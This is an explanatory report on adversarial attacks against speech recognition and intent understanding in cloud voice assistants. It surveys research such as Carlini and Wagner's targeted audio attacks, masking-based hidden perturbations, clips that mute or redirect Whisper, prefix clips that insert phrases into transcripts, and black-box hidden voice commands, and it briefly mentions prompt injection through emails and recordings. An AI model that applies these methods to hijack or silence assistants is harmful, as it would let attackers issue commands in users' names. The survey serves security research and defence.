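# Adversarial attacks on speech recognition and language understanding in cloud voice assistants

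## What happens in the cloud when someone speaks to a voice assistant, and what can an attacker change?

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri, is a program that carries out spoken requests like setting an alarm, playing a song or switching off a light. The phone or speaker records what someone says and sends the recording to the company's servers, the cloud, where machine-learning models work out which words the person spoke and what the person wants. These models make mistakes, and since the mid-2010s researchers have shown that an attacker can cause mistakes deliberately, with sounds that people take for noise or music, or with wording that people understand correctly.

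### From the wake word to the reminder

The older design passes a request such as "remind me to call Alice at nine" along a chain of separate steps. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020), a review of security and privacy research, describes them in detail.

A small detector on the device listens all the time for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". In the 2020 design, nothing else runs locally. Once the detector fires, the device starts recording and sends everything that follows to the cloud. Signal processing cleans the recording, using several microphones to roughly locate the voice and echo cancellation to remove some of the unwanted sound.

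Speech recognition, the step that turns audio into text, comes next. A digital recording is a list of numbers, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, a two-second request is a list of 32,000 numbers. Traditional systems first convert this list into features, which describe how much energy each short slice of sound has at different pitches. An acoustic model matches the features to speech sounds, and a language model picks the most likely words, such as "call Alice" rather than "call a lease". Many later systems do all of this in one neural network.

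Language understanding then turns the text into something a program can act on. An intent classifier assigns the request to an intent, one action from a fixed list, and a companion model picks out the slots, the details which that action needs. If a detail is missing or ambiguous, a component that Edu and colleagues call the intent manager asks the user. For the Alice request the outputs look roughly like this:

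| Step | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Wake-word detector | yes, start recording |
| Recording | about 32,000 numbers |
| Speech recognition | "remind me to call alice at nine" |
| Intent classifier | create reminder |
| Slots | task: "call alice"; time: "nine" |
| Intent manager | "Nine in the morning or in the evening?" |
| Reminder app | an entry for 21:00 and a confirmation |
| Speech synthesis | the confirmation, spoken aloud |

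The assistant first looks for one of the company's own apps. If none fits, it can pass the request to a third-party voice app, which Amazon calls a skill and Google called an action. Users can ask for such an app by name, or the assistant can choose one based on the content of the request. The app usually runs on the developer's own server. Amazon's store held more than 70,000 skills in 2020 and Google's more than 2,000 actions. Requests to control a lamp or a lock also pass through the device maker's cloud.

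The intent classifier receives only the text, so it can't check the words against the recording. If speech recognition writes "call Alex", the reminder will be about Alex, even if the user said another name. Edu and colleagues therefore separate attacks that corrupt the transcript ("adversarial ML") from attacks that exploit what the system does with it ("adversarial NLP", for natural language processing). The labels are awkward, since both kinds of attack involve machine learning, but the division is useful because sound attacks mostly belong to the first group and wording attacks to the second.

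### The newer design, and who uses it

A large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to continue passages and follow instructions, can replace the intent classifier, the slots and the intent manager. It receives the transcript, the conversation so far and short descriptions of the tools, or functions, that it may call. For the Alice request, it would write a call to the reminder function with "call Alice" and 21:00 filled in. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, and the model writes the reply. The model can also make several calls in a row, or look something up before it acts. An audio-language model takes the sound itself as input, so a separate transcript isn't needed.

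By the end of 2026 all three big assistants have moved towards this design, though the old chain has not disappeared.

Google (2025) announced that its Gemini models would become the new foundation of its home products. On phones, tablets, watches and headphones, and in Android Auto, Google began shutting down the old Assistant on 4 September 2026, with no way to switch back (The Decoder, *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026*). The change was reaching users widely by the end of that month (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). Households can move their speakers to Gemini now, though Google's help page warns that the move is permanent. Assistant will keep running on home devices until 2 August 2027, a date quoted from the company in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Two identical speakers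 may therefore run different designs, so a study that names only the device doesn't show which design was attacked.

Google (2026), in its release notes for the home products, says the new assistant combines context clues to choose between controlling a device, playing media and setting an alarm. The intent classifier used to make this choice with fewer inputs. Two other changes in the notes are relevant to security. Since April 2026, users have been able to turn on a mode that keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer, so a follow-up needs no wake word. This mode comes with a detector for background chatter. Google also made simple commands to lights and plugs up to 1.5 seconds faster by streamlining how it recognises them. It doesn't explain how this works, and something like the old classifier may well still handle "turn on the kitchen lights".

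Apple's version is Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June. Gizmodo reported that it arrived as an English-only beta on 14 September. Apple added languages on 26 October. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's statement that Siri AI remains unavailable in the EU on iPhones, iPads and watches. Apple built Siri AI's five models with Google. Two run on the device and three on servers, and the most capable server model handles tool use and complex reasoning. The system orchestrator connects the models to a search index and a set of app functions on the device. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* notes that one of the device models accepts speech as direct input. Apple credits that model with better dictation but does not say whether a spoken request to Siri skips the transcript, so it is too early to call Siri an audio-language model.

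Amazon took the same approach with Alexa+, announced in February 2025, which uses large language models to call services. The attacks on Alexa in the review by Edu and colleagues all predate Alexa+.

The old Assistant's speech recognition was already a statistical model, and often the intent classifier was too, which is why adversarial examples worked on them. The Decoder is therefore only half right to contrast the "deterministic" old Assistant with the probabilistic language model that replaces it.

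### What counts as an attack

Call the original input x, the model f and its output f(x). An attacker adds a perturbation d and submits x + d. The result is an adversarial example if d is small, or at least passes unnoticed, and the model errs where a person would not. In an untargeted attack any error will do:

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where f(x) was correct.

In a targeted attack the attacker wants one chosen output t:

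f(x + d) = t.

For the Alice recording, x is the list of 32,000 numbers and d is a second list of the same length. The attacker adds each number in d to the corresponding number in x. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript comes out as nonsense. A targeted attack has to produce a specific transcript, such as "cancel all my alarms", which is much harder because almost all possible errors produce some other transcript.

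"Small" needs a measure. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, give the usual one, a bound on the size of the perturbation:

‖d‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of a list of numbers. One common norm takes the largest change to any single number. Another takes the square root of the sum of squares, which increases with the total energy of the added sound. Researchers also report a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels, the perturbation has a hundredth of the energy of the original recording.

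These numbers don't measure what a listener notices. A person can hear a faint hiss in a silent room but miss a much louder one under a drum. Wang and colleagues therefore find the bound inadequate by itself, and describe attacks that place the perturbation close to frequencies already present in the recording, where people tend to miss it. Other attacks drop the requirement to stay close to an original recording and produce noise in which people hear no words but speech recognition detects a command.

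For changes in wording, the plus sign is only figurative. The perturbation might be a synonym, an extra "please" or a typing error, and it is "small" if a reader still takes the sentence for the same request. No norm measures this, so a person has to judge it, and the success of a wording attack depends a good deal on how strict that person is.

The definition also excludes some famous incidents. Edu and colleagues mention a Burger King television advert that prompted Google's smart speakers to read out information about the Whopper hamburger. The advert exploited the lack of any check on who was talking. No model made an error, because the devices picked up the same words as viewers and interpreted them the same way.

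### What the attacker knows, and how the input arrives

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a tiny change to each number in the recording would shift the output. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa are black boxes to everyone outside the companies that run them. An outsider can attack a surrogate, which is a model they do have, and hope for transfer, meaning that the same input also works on the hidden model. Researchers disagree about how often transfer happens. Edu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that models for the same task tend to be vulnerable to similar inputs even when their designs and training data differ. Three years later, Wang and colleagues tested Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby and found white-box attacks ineffective in black-box conditions.

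How the audio reaches the model matters as much as what the attacker knows. An attacker who submits a file controls every number that the model receives. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound, which loses energy and bounces off walls and furniture before a microphone picks it up. A telephone line adds its own distortions and delays. Wang and colleagues classify 30 published attacks on speech recognition, 25 of them targeted. By their account, all 30 work as files, 19 work over the air and 2 work over a phone line, so a success rate means little unless the channel is reported with it.

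Word error rate, the standard measure for speech recognition, is

(S + D + I) / N,

where S counts wrong words, D missing words, I added words, and N the words actually spoken. The Alice request has seven. If the transcript reads "remind me to call Alice at five", the word error rate is 1/7, or 14%, and the user misses the call. If it reads "please remind me to call Alice at nine", the rate is again 14% and nothing has gone wrong. The measure suits untargeted attacks, which aim to drive it up (it can pass 100% when the transcript contains many added words), but it is a poor guide to harm.

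The success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim. In a targeted attack on speech recognition, success may require a transcript that matches the target word for word, or only that the assistant carries out the command. In an attack on an intent classifier, success usually means that the classifier outputs a wrong intent. Two studies that both report an 80% success rate can therefore have measured different things.

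This report covers attacks that mislead a trained model through its inputs. It excludes ultrasound and laser attacks because they exploit the microphone, which converts a signal people can't hear into one that resembles speech. It also excludes poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from.

### What the attacker controls

The classic attacker controls the sound that reaches the device. The attacker needs a loudspeaker nearby, or a way to play audio through someone else's, such as a music track, a broadcast or a phone call. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who hides a command in a song cannot know when the victim will play it, while a phone call reaches a particular person but degrades the signal. The wake word is a weak barrier because users pick it from a short, well-known list, and in the systems that Edu and colleagues reviewed, it was the only check before the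 device accepted a command.

An attacker who can choose the words of a request to another person's assistant could usually just ask for what they want. Changing the wording is mainly useful when a filter blocks the plain request, or when the attacker can influence how other people phrase theirs. Much of the research on changed wording is better read as a stress test, since honest users also phrase requests in ways the developers didn't anticipate.

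Developers of third-party apps can divert a user's request without altering it. They choose the app's name and the sample phrases the assistant uses to determine when to open it, and a name that sounds like a popular app's can draw requests meant for that app. Edu and colleagues found no limit on how many apps one developer could register, and noted that developers could change an app after the assistant's provider had vetted it.

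The last position barely existed in the old chain. An assistant processes material from strangers when it searches messages and emails or answers questions about what is on the screen, as Siri AI does, or when it summarises a recording for a user. Whoever sent the email or made the recording can plant instructions in it, a technique known as prompt injection, without being near the microphone. Edu and colleagues' 2020 classification has no category for this attacker.

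## How can a small change in sound make speech recognition write a chosen sentence?

Engineers train a speech recognition model by adjusting its parameters until it transcribes recordings correctly. A white-box attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the recording until the model writes the wrong words. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method to make Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open model that spells out its transcripts letter by letter, write whole sentences of their choice. Later attacks hide the changes to the recording better and fool newer models, but most still use the same method.

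### From sound to letters

DeepSpeech splits each second of a recording into 50 frames. For each frame it outputs the probabilities of 28 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, and a blank that stands for "no new letter here". A letter may fill anywhere from one frame to ten, depending on how long it is drawn out, so the model turns a row of symbols into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the row "c c a l – l" becomes "call", because the blank keeps the two l's from merging.

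Many rows lead to the same text, and each of them is an alignment of that text. Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, adds up their probabilities:

P(text | x) = Σ (over all alignments of the text) Π (over all frames i) pᵢ(symbol in frame i).

The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, so it is low when the text is likely. Developers minimise it for the correct transcript during training, while an attacker minimises it for the sentence they want transcribed.

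Two frames and three symbols are enough to see how this works. Say the model outputs these probabilities:

| | a | b | blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frame 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Frame 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Three alignments spell "a", namely "a a", "a –" and "– a". Another three spell "b".

P("a") = 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.375

P("b") = 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.308

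The rest of the probability belongs to "ab", "ba" and the empty text. The model writes "a".

Suppose an attacker moves three percentage points from a to b in each frame. Frame 1 becomes 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25, and frame 2 becomes 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45.

P("a") = 0.37 × 0.27 + 0.37 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.27 = 0.334

P("b") = 0.38 × 0.28 + 0.38 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.347

The model writes "b", although no probability has changed by more than 0.03. The CTC loss for "b" has fallen from 1.18 to 1.06 (using natural logarithms).

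In this sum, raising the probability of b has a larger effect in frame 1 than in frame 2. Raising it in frame 1 helps whenever frame 2 is b or blank, which has a probability of 0.70. Raising it in frame 2 helps whenever frame 1 is b or blank, which has a probability of 0.60. These two numbers are slopes, the rates at which P("b") changes with a small change in each frame's probability of b.

An attacker can change the probabilities only by changing the sound. Every step from the sound to the loss, including the conversion of the recording into frequencies, is a formula with a slope. Multiplying these slopes backwards through all the steps gives the gradient, which shows whether to nudge each of the 32,000 numbers in a two-second request up or down. Such a request has 100 frames, so there are 28¹⁰⁰ possible rows of symbols, far too many to list. A standard algorithm still computes the exact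 sum by moving through the frames in order and reusing partial sums.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

For a perturbation d and a target t, the attack solves

minimise ‖d‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + d, t), while the peak of d stays below a limit.

The first term keeps the perturbation quiet, and the second moves the transcript towards the target. The weight c sets how much extra noise the attacker accepts for a given drop in the loss. Carlini and Wagner start with a high limit on the perturbation's peak, find a perturbation that works, then lower the limit and search again from there until they can't find another solution.

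The researchers took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, and picked ten random wrong sentences as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, meaning that each transcript matched its target exactly.

To measure loudness, they compared the largest number in the perturbation with the largest in the recording. The mean was −31 decibels, which puts the peak of the perturbation at about 3% of the recording's peak. The spread was wide, though. The 95% interval ran from −45 decibels, or about half a percent, to −15 decibels, or 18%, which is hardly a whisper. (These figures compare peaks, so they aren't interchangeable with the signal-to-noise ratios in later papers, which compare energy.)

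Each additional letter in the target required about 0.1 decibels more distortion. Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, which may be because they contain more sounds. An attacker can delete the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that already resembles the target. Deleting sounds takes little distortion, since a change quieter than −45 decibels was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing. Building speech from scratch takes more, and hiding sentences in five-second clips of classical music required an average of −20 decibels. A change of −18 decibels could make the model write 50 letters per second, one for every frame, which is much faster than anyone talks.

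They also found that minimising the CTC loss makes unnecessary changes to the audio. If the model already writes "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", it keeps making the A more A-like when only the X needs to change. Their improved version fixes one alignment and penalises a frame only while another symbol scores higher than the target symbol. This reduced the mean to −38 decibels, but the result is only reliable against a greedy decoder, which picks the single most likely alignment. Against a beam-search decoder, which compares several candidate texts, the transcript often moved towards the target without reaching it, so −31 decibels is the safer figure to quote.

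The attack had serious limits in 2018. Creating one adversarial example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example in batches of ten, and each perturbation worked on only one recording. Adding a little random noise was enough to make an example fail. Carlini and Wagner could make examples that survived such noise or MP3 compression with perturbations 10 to 15 decibels louder, but none of their examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

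In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) reproduced the main result on a later version of DeepSpeech, in English and German. They tried 40 attacks in each language for each of four kinds of target: an unrelated sentence of similar length, one 50% longer, one 50% shorter, and the original sentence with a negation inserted. Success rates were between 97.5% and 100%. The negation is the most relevant to assistants, because one added word can cancel a request. German took less effort to attack, but the German model also had less training data and nearly twice the word error rate, so the difference may have little to do with the language.

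### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

Early coverage overstated how quiet these perturbations were. In 2018, The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* said the altered clip sounds identical to the original, but two thirds of listeners heard noise when researchers later asked them.

Limiting the peak of the added sound leaves a faint hiss over the whole recording, including the pauses, where it is easy to hear. Attackers can hide the sound better by using auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches inaudible. MP3 compression uses the same effect to decide which parts of a song to discard. For every short slice of a recording and every frequency, a hearing model can calculate a masking threshold, the level below which people won't notice an added sound. The attacker keeps the changes to the recording below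 this threshold.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the hearing thresholds from MP3 to attack Kaldi, an open speech recognition toolkit that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. They chose Kaldi partly because their reverse engineering of an Amazon Echo's firmware suggested the device used it. At each step of the optimisation, they scaled the gradient by how far the added sound was below the threshold, so most of the change went where listeners were least likely to hear it.

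The thresholds made the attack harder. Without them, the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence was 1.4% (a lower rate means a more successful attack). With them, it rose to 64%, even though the perturbation was allowed to exceed the thresholds by 20 decibels. Choosing a better alignment between the attacker's sentence and the recording lowered it to 36%. More computation helped further, and the best setting succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts. This widely quoted 98% comes from a setting that allowed the perturbation to exceed the thresholds by up to 40 decibels. When the perturbation could not exceed the thresholds at all, the attack still succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts on music.

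In the first listening test, 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproof room typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original clips and 12.61% on the attacked ones, and nobody made out a hidden sentence. The perturbation didn't make the speech harder to understand, but this doesn't show that listeners failed to notice it. In a second test, of sound quality, the 27 listeners whose answers counted rated the masked attacks clearly above the unmasked ones, but usually below the originals.

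Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to an inaudible attack. They attacked Lingvo, a neural network that writes text directly without CTC, and added a penalty for audible sound to the loss:

loss = (loss for the target sentence) + α · (average amount by which d exceeds the masking threshold).

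Optimising both terms at once didn't work well, so the researchers first found a small perturbation that produced the target sentence, then dropped the limit on its size and pushed it under the threshold. They raised α while the attack worked and lowered α when it failed. All 1,000 attacks on recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, succeeded. By comparison, Lingvo transcribed only 59% of the unaltered recordings without any mistake.

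They recruited 80 people online for three listening tests and excluded three who failed simple control questions:

| Question | Original audio | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there any noise in this clip? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Is this clip identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |
| Which of two clips is the more natural? (chose the original) | – | 66% | 82% |

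The first row matters most for an unsuspecting listener who hears a single clip, and the difference between 19% and 23% is not statistically significant. The other rows show that people can still tell the clips apart when they can compare them with the original. Guessing would give 50% in the last row.

Markert and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech with success rates of 95% to 100%. But none of the masked examples worked after a simulation of room echoes, and the versions that Qin and colleagues built to withstand the echoes were audible again.

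*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters the features a speech model has learned and synthesises a new recording from them, rather than adding noise. A human study suggested that the result sounds similar to clean speech, though the paper recommends larger tests.

### What Whisper changed

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a family of open models that it trained on 680,000 hours of speech with transcripts. Whisper has no frames to align. One part of the network encodes the sound, and another writes the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on the sound and on everything written so far:

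P(text | x) = Π (over all tokens m) P(token m | earlier tokens, x).

The attacker only has to replace the CTC loss with the negative logarithm of this product. Olivier and Raj (2022) tried this on all sizes of Whisper with LibriSpeech recordings in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. The table below gives the results for the multilingual models. The middle columns show word error rates on 75 recordings, and the last column shows how often the model wrote one fixed target sentence exactly.

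| Model (parameters) | Clean | Random noise, 0 dB | Untargeted attack, 40 dB | Targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny (39 million) | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 |
| Base (74 million) | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 |
| Small (244 million) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 |
| Medium (769 million) | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 |
| Large (1,550 million) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 |

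The random noise here has as much energy as the speech and about ten thousand times as much as the perturbation, but the two do about the same damage in every row. Whisper handles random noise much better than a similarly sized model that Olivier and Raj also tested, which has a similar design but far less training data. Whisper had no such advantage against untargeted attacks, so its larger training set improved its robustness to random noise but not to these attacks.

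The targeted results come from only 17 recordings per model, which is too few to rank the model sizes. However, attacks on the larger multilingual models did need louder perturbations, with a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels for the largest model.

Carlini and Wagner's method failed on Whisper at first because the first token was particularly hard to change. Giving that token extra weight in the loss solved the problem. Olivier and Raj also found an easier attack on multilingual Whisper, which identifies the language before it transcribes. A perturbation at 45 decibels could make it identify the wrong language. The word error rate then exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in the training data.

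### One clip for every sentence

All the targeted attacks described so far need the recording in advance. Optimising a perturbation for it can take an hour, so these attacks can't be used on live speech. A universal attack avoids this problem by training one perturbation on many recordings, so that it also works on speech the attacker has never heard.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, used this to silence the model. Whisper's vocabulary includes a special marker for the end of the transcript, and when the model outputs it, it stops writing. The researchers looked for a short clip u that makes this marker the first thing Whisper writes, whatever speech follows:

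maximise Π (over training recordings j) P(first token = end marker | u followed by xⱼ).

The clip lasts 0.64 seconds and probably sounds like static. A separate clip was trained for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested on 2,939 new recordings. Whisper wrote nothing for 97.8% to 99.7% of them. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The clips also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings, where Whisper wrote nothing for at least 92% of recordings. When the multilingual models were set to translate instead of transcribe, the clip for the tiny model still worked at least 94% of the time, but the one for the medium model worked only 10% to 51% of the time, depending on the language.

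Most failures involved long recordings, and even then the transcript usually lost many of its words. When the attack on the medium model worked, the first output token was over 20 times more sensitive to the clip than to the speech, but it was more sensitive to the speech when the attack failed. A clip trained on one Whisper model is unlikely to silence another.

The software also gives Whisper a marker that determines whether it transcribes or translates. An outsider can't change this marker, but Raina and Gales (2024) overrode it with sound in *Controlling Whisper*. When French speech followed their clip, Whisper medium translated it into English although it was set to transcribe. The output was English in about 98% of cases, and the translations were nearly as good as those from the real translation mode. This required a five-second clip with an amplitude limit a hundred times higher than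 in the muting attack. At the length and loudness of the muting clip, the output was English in 43% of cases.

Whisper either translated the whole recording or transcribed it as if the clip weren't there. A stronger clip only increased the share of recordings that Whisper translated.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) extended the idea from special markers to ordinary text and from Whisper to 13 open models, including ones that use CTC. Its clips last about a second and are shaped to resemble everyday sounds such as notification tones or car horns. One type inserts the attacker's chosen phrase before the user's own words, with an average success rate of 97.6%. Another replaces the whole transcript and succeeded in 93.4% of cases. A third ruins the transcript, raising the word error rate to 118%. Liu and colleagues point out that the sound used in an earlier universal attack, AdvPulse,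 could also be played at any moment, but that attack had been tested only on narrow tasks such as telling ten commands apart.

Inserting a phrase is the most worrying attack for an assistant. The transcript looks normal because it still contains what the user said, but a language model that processes it also receives the attacker's phrase at the start. However, the clip has to come first in the recording. If an assistant starts recording right after the wake word, the attacker can play the clip only in the short gap before the user continues speaking.

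### Guessing what the speaker will say next

A perturbation made for one sentence can exploit details of that sentence, which a universal clip can't. In live speech, though, the attacker has to act before hearing the words. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by predicting the words. Their untargeted attack transcribes one to four seconds of speech and uses Llama 3, an open language model, to continue the text. A second network then turns the sound and the predicted text into a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows.

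The test attacked wav2vec 2.0, an open model that uses CTC, with LibriSpeech recordings and a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. In the attack's best case, the word error rate rose from 2% to 35.6%. The same attack system without any text raised it to 15.2%, and an earlier live attack raised it to 12.2%.

The best case assumes that the system needs no time to compute. In fact it takes 0.6 seconds on average, and the advantage of the text shrinks quickly once there is a delay. These are the word error rates averaged over the four listening times:

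| Delay | Sound and predicted text | Sound only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% |

It's also unclear whether the attack benefits from prediction itself. When Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the model's own transcript of the upcoming words, the attack usually got weaker. Having text as an input is useful for some reason, but apparently not because it reveals what the person will say. The comparison with an offline attack, which saw the whole recording and still did worse at zero delay, is not very informative. An attacker with the whole recording can produce every perturbation that a live attacker can, so a better optimisation would have at least matched the live result.

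The perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper. One reason Xie and colleagues suggest is that Whisper can use the surrounding words to override a damaged stretch of sound.

### Why such inputs exist

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that the score of a wrong letter changes by

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

when the attacker adds d₁ to the first number in the recording, d₂ to the second, and so on. Let all the weights have size w and all the changes size e. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every sign so that all the terms add up, which gives n·w·e. With random noise most of the terms cancel, and the typical total is only √n·w·e. For the 32,000 numbers in a two-second request, the noise would have to be about 179 times stronger, or 45 decibels louder, to have the same effect. The gap that Olivier and Raj measured on Whisper was about 40 decibels.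 Real networks aren't linear, so the match is partly luck, but the sum explains why robustness to random noise says so little about robustness to an attacker.

Carlini and Wagner could not make a model write a chosen sentence by taking one large step in the direction of the gradient. The loss fell quickly, then levelled off well before the model wrote the target. They reached it only by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient each time. A single step can cause errors, but it adds few on recent models. In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) used single-step attacks at about 25 decibels, which raised the word error rate of the smallest Whisper model from 5.6% to 10.3% and that of a compressed version of the large model from 2.1% to 3.8%.

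The models also use parts of the sound that people don't hear. In the attack by Schönherr and colleagues, Kaldi's features are logarithms of the energy at each frequency, with no hearing threshold applied. The slope of log E is 1/E, so adding a little energy changes a feature most where the recording has little. This includes quiet frequencies next to loud ones, where masking hides the addition from a listener. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from relying on these frequencies, because they carry real information about speech. Whisper's end marker is a more extreme case. Ordinary training teaches the model not to output the marker first when a recording contains speech, but the training recordings contain no noise optimised to trigger it.

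The language prior, the model's estimate of which words tend to follow each other, can also help the attacker. Once Whisper has written the beginning of a fluent sentence, the rest becomes more likely whatever the audio contains. This would explain why Olivier and Raj found the first token hardest to change, and why Whisper switched languages completely or not at all. When Raina and Gales put their clip in front of Russian speech, 167 translations contained the invented opening "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the clip. Whisper had apparently treated the noise as speech and filled in a plausible phrase.

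But the same expectation can also repair damaged words, and Xie and colleagues suspect this happened when their attack failed on Whisper. It probably makes the first words of a sentence harder to change, but makes the rest easier to control once those words are wrong. None of these experiments isolates the effect. A direct test would use the same attack to produce a fluent sentence and the same words in scrambled order, then compare how loud the perturbation has to be for each.

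## Can an attack work on a cloud model whose internals are hidden?

The attacks on DeepSpeech and Whisper need a gradient, which only someone with the model's parameters can calculate. A commercial service returns only a transcript and sometimes a confidence score, which estimates how likely the transcript is to be correct. Researchers have worked around this in four ways. They distort sound in ways that speech recognition systems ignore, query a service many times and learn from the transcripts, build the attack on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one, or search through synthetic speech for a natural-sounding clip that the service transcribes incorrectly.

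All four cause errors, often with little effort. Making the model recognize a chosen command is harder, but an outsider can do it fairly reliably with sound that people take for noise or garbled speech. Hiding a command in harmless-sounding audio such as music has taken far more queries, and turning a user's own words into a different command works less often.

### Commands that sound like noise

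In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues presented hidden voice commands, which a recogniser transcribes correctly although people can't make out any words. They attacked one model whose parameters they knew and another they could only query. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) reports that these sounds worked only through the loudspeaker used to create them. Its own attack avoids this limit by targeting a step that most recognisers share.

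Speech recognisers convert sound into features. A Fourier transform splits each short slice of the recording into frequencies and gives each frequency two numbers, a and b. These determine the frequency's strength, √(a² + b²), and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle where the slice begins. Most recognisers keep the strength and discard the phase, so different sounds can produce the same features.

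A slice of four numbers, (1, 2, 0, 0), has the same four frequency strengths (3, √5, 1 and √5) when it is played backwards as (0, 0, 2, 1). In a real attack the match is only approximate, because the attacker's slices don't line up with the recogniser's. But reversing many tiny stretches of a recording makes it jagged and hard for people to follow, while the recogniser's features stay close to those of the original.

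Abdullah and colleagues used this trick and three others. They randomised the phases, added high-pitched tones that recognisers filter out first, and sped up the speech. They made many distorted versions of each phrase, sent them to the recogniser, and kept the worst-sounding version that it still transcribed correctly.

This worked for every phrase Abdullah and colleagues tried on ten recognisers, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and finding the first working version took a few minutes. The 100% success rate means that at least one version of each phrase was recognised. It doesn't measure how often a random version would be. They then played the most distorted versions through a loudspeaker one foot from a microphone. Google's and Microsoft's services transcribed all four phrases, IBM's three, and Facebook's Wit.ai two.

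The attack is targeted, but it needs no optimisation towards a target because the attacker starts with a plain recording of the command. In a sense the recogniser makes no error, since it correctly transcribes words from the original recording that people in the room cannot make out. Abdullah and colleagues therefore doubt that a more robust model would help, because the model receives nearly the same features with or without the attack.

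### Removing the weak frequencies

The same group at the University of Florida also tried the reverse, producing speech that people understand but recognisers mistranscribe. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) imagined a dissident whose phone calls a government transcribes in bulk. The title comes from one of their results, in which a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a small town in Florida.

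The attack splits a recording into frequencies, deletes those weaker than some threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The attacker needs only the model's transcript of the result, and raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct or lowers it to recover some sound quality if the transcript is wrong. Halving the remaining range each time finds a good threshold in at most 15 queries.

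Deleting a very small part of the sound's energy can greatly change the features a recogniser uses. Suppose that a slice of speech has three frequency bands with energies of 1,000, 100 and 1. Deleting the weakest removes less than 0.1% of the energy, and a listener would hardly notice. But many recognisers, including Kaldi, use the logarithm of the energy. With base-10 logarithms, the three features are 3, 2 and 0 before the deletion. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so software substitutes some small number for the energy of an empty band. If that number is a millionth, the third feature falls from 0 to −6, which is twice the original difference between the features of the strongest and weakest bands.

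Real bands contain several frequencies, so the attack has to delete most of them to empty a band. Some recognisers also learn their own features. Abdullah and colleagues examined one of these, DeepSpeech 2, and found that the deletions affected its early layers most. Later layers, which combine information over time, corrected part of the damage, but the transcript was still wrong.

The attack eventually made five recognisers, including two of Google's, get at least 85% of single words wrong, with less distortion than an old mobile phone codec causes. Google's model for phone calls withstood the attack longer than its model for clean speech, probably because its training data was noisier. Vowels were the easiest sounds to attack with this method. Altering a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long on average, could also cause errors in the words after it. The researchers estimated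 that Wit.ai would get seven of the next ten words wrong and Google's ordinary model two. In one case, "The emperor had a mean temper" became "syempre Hanuman Temple".

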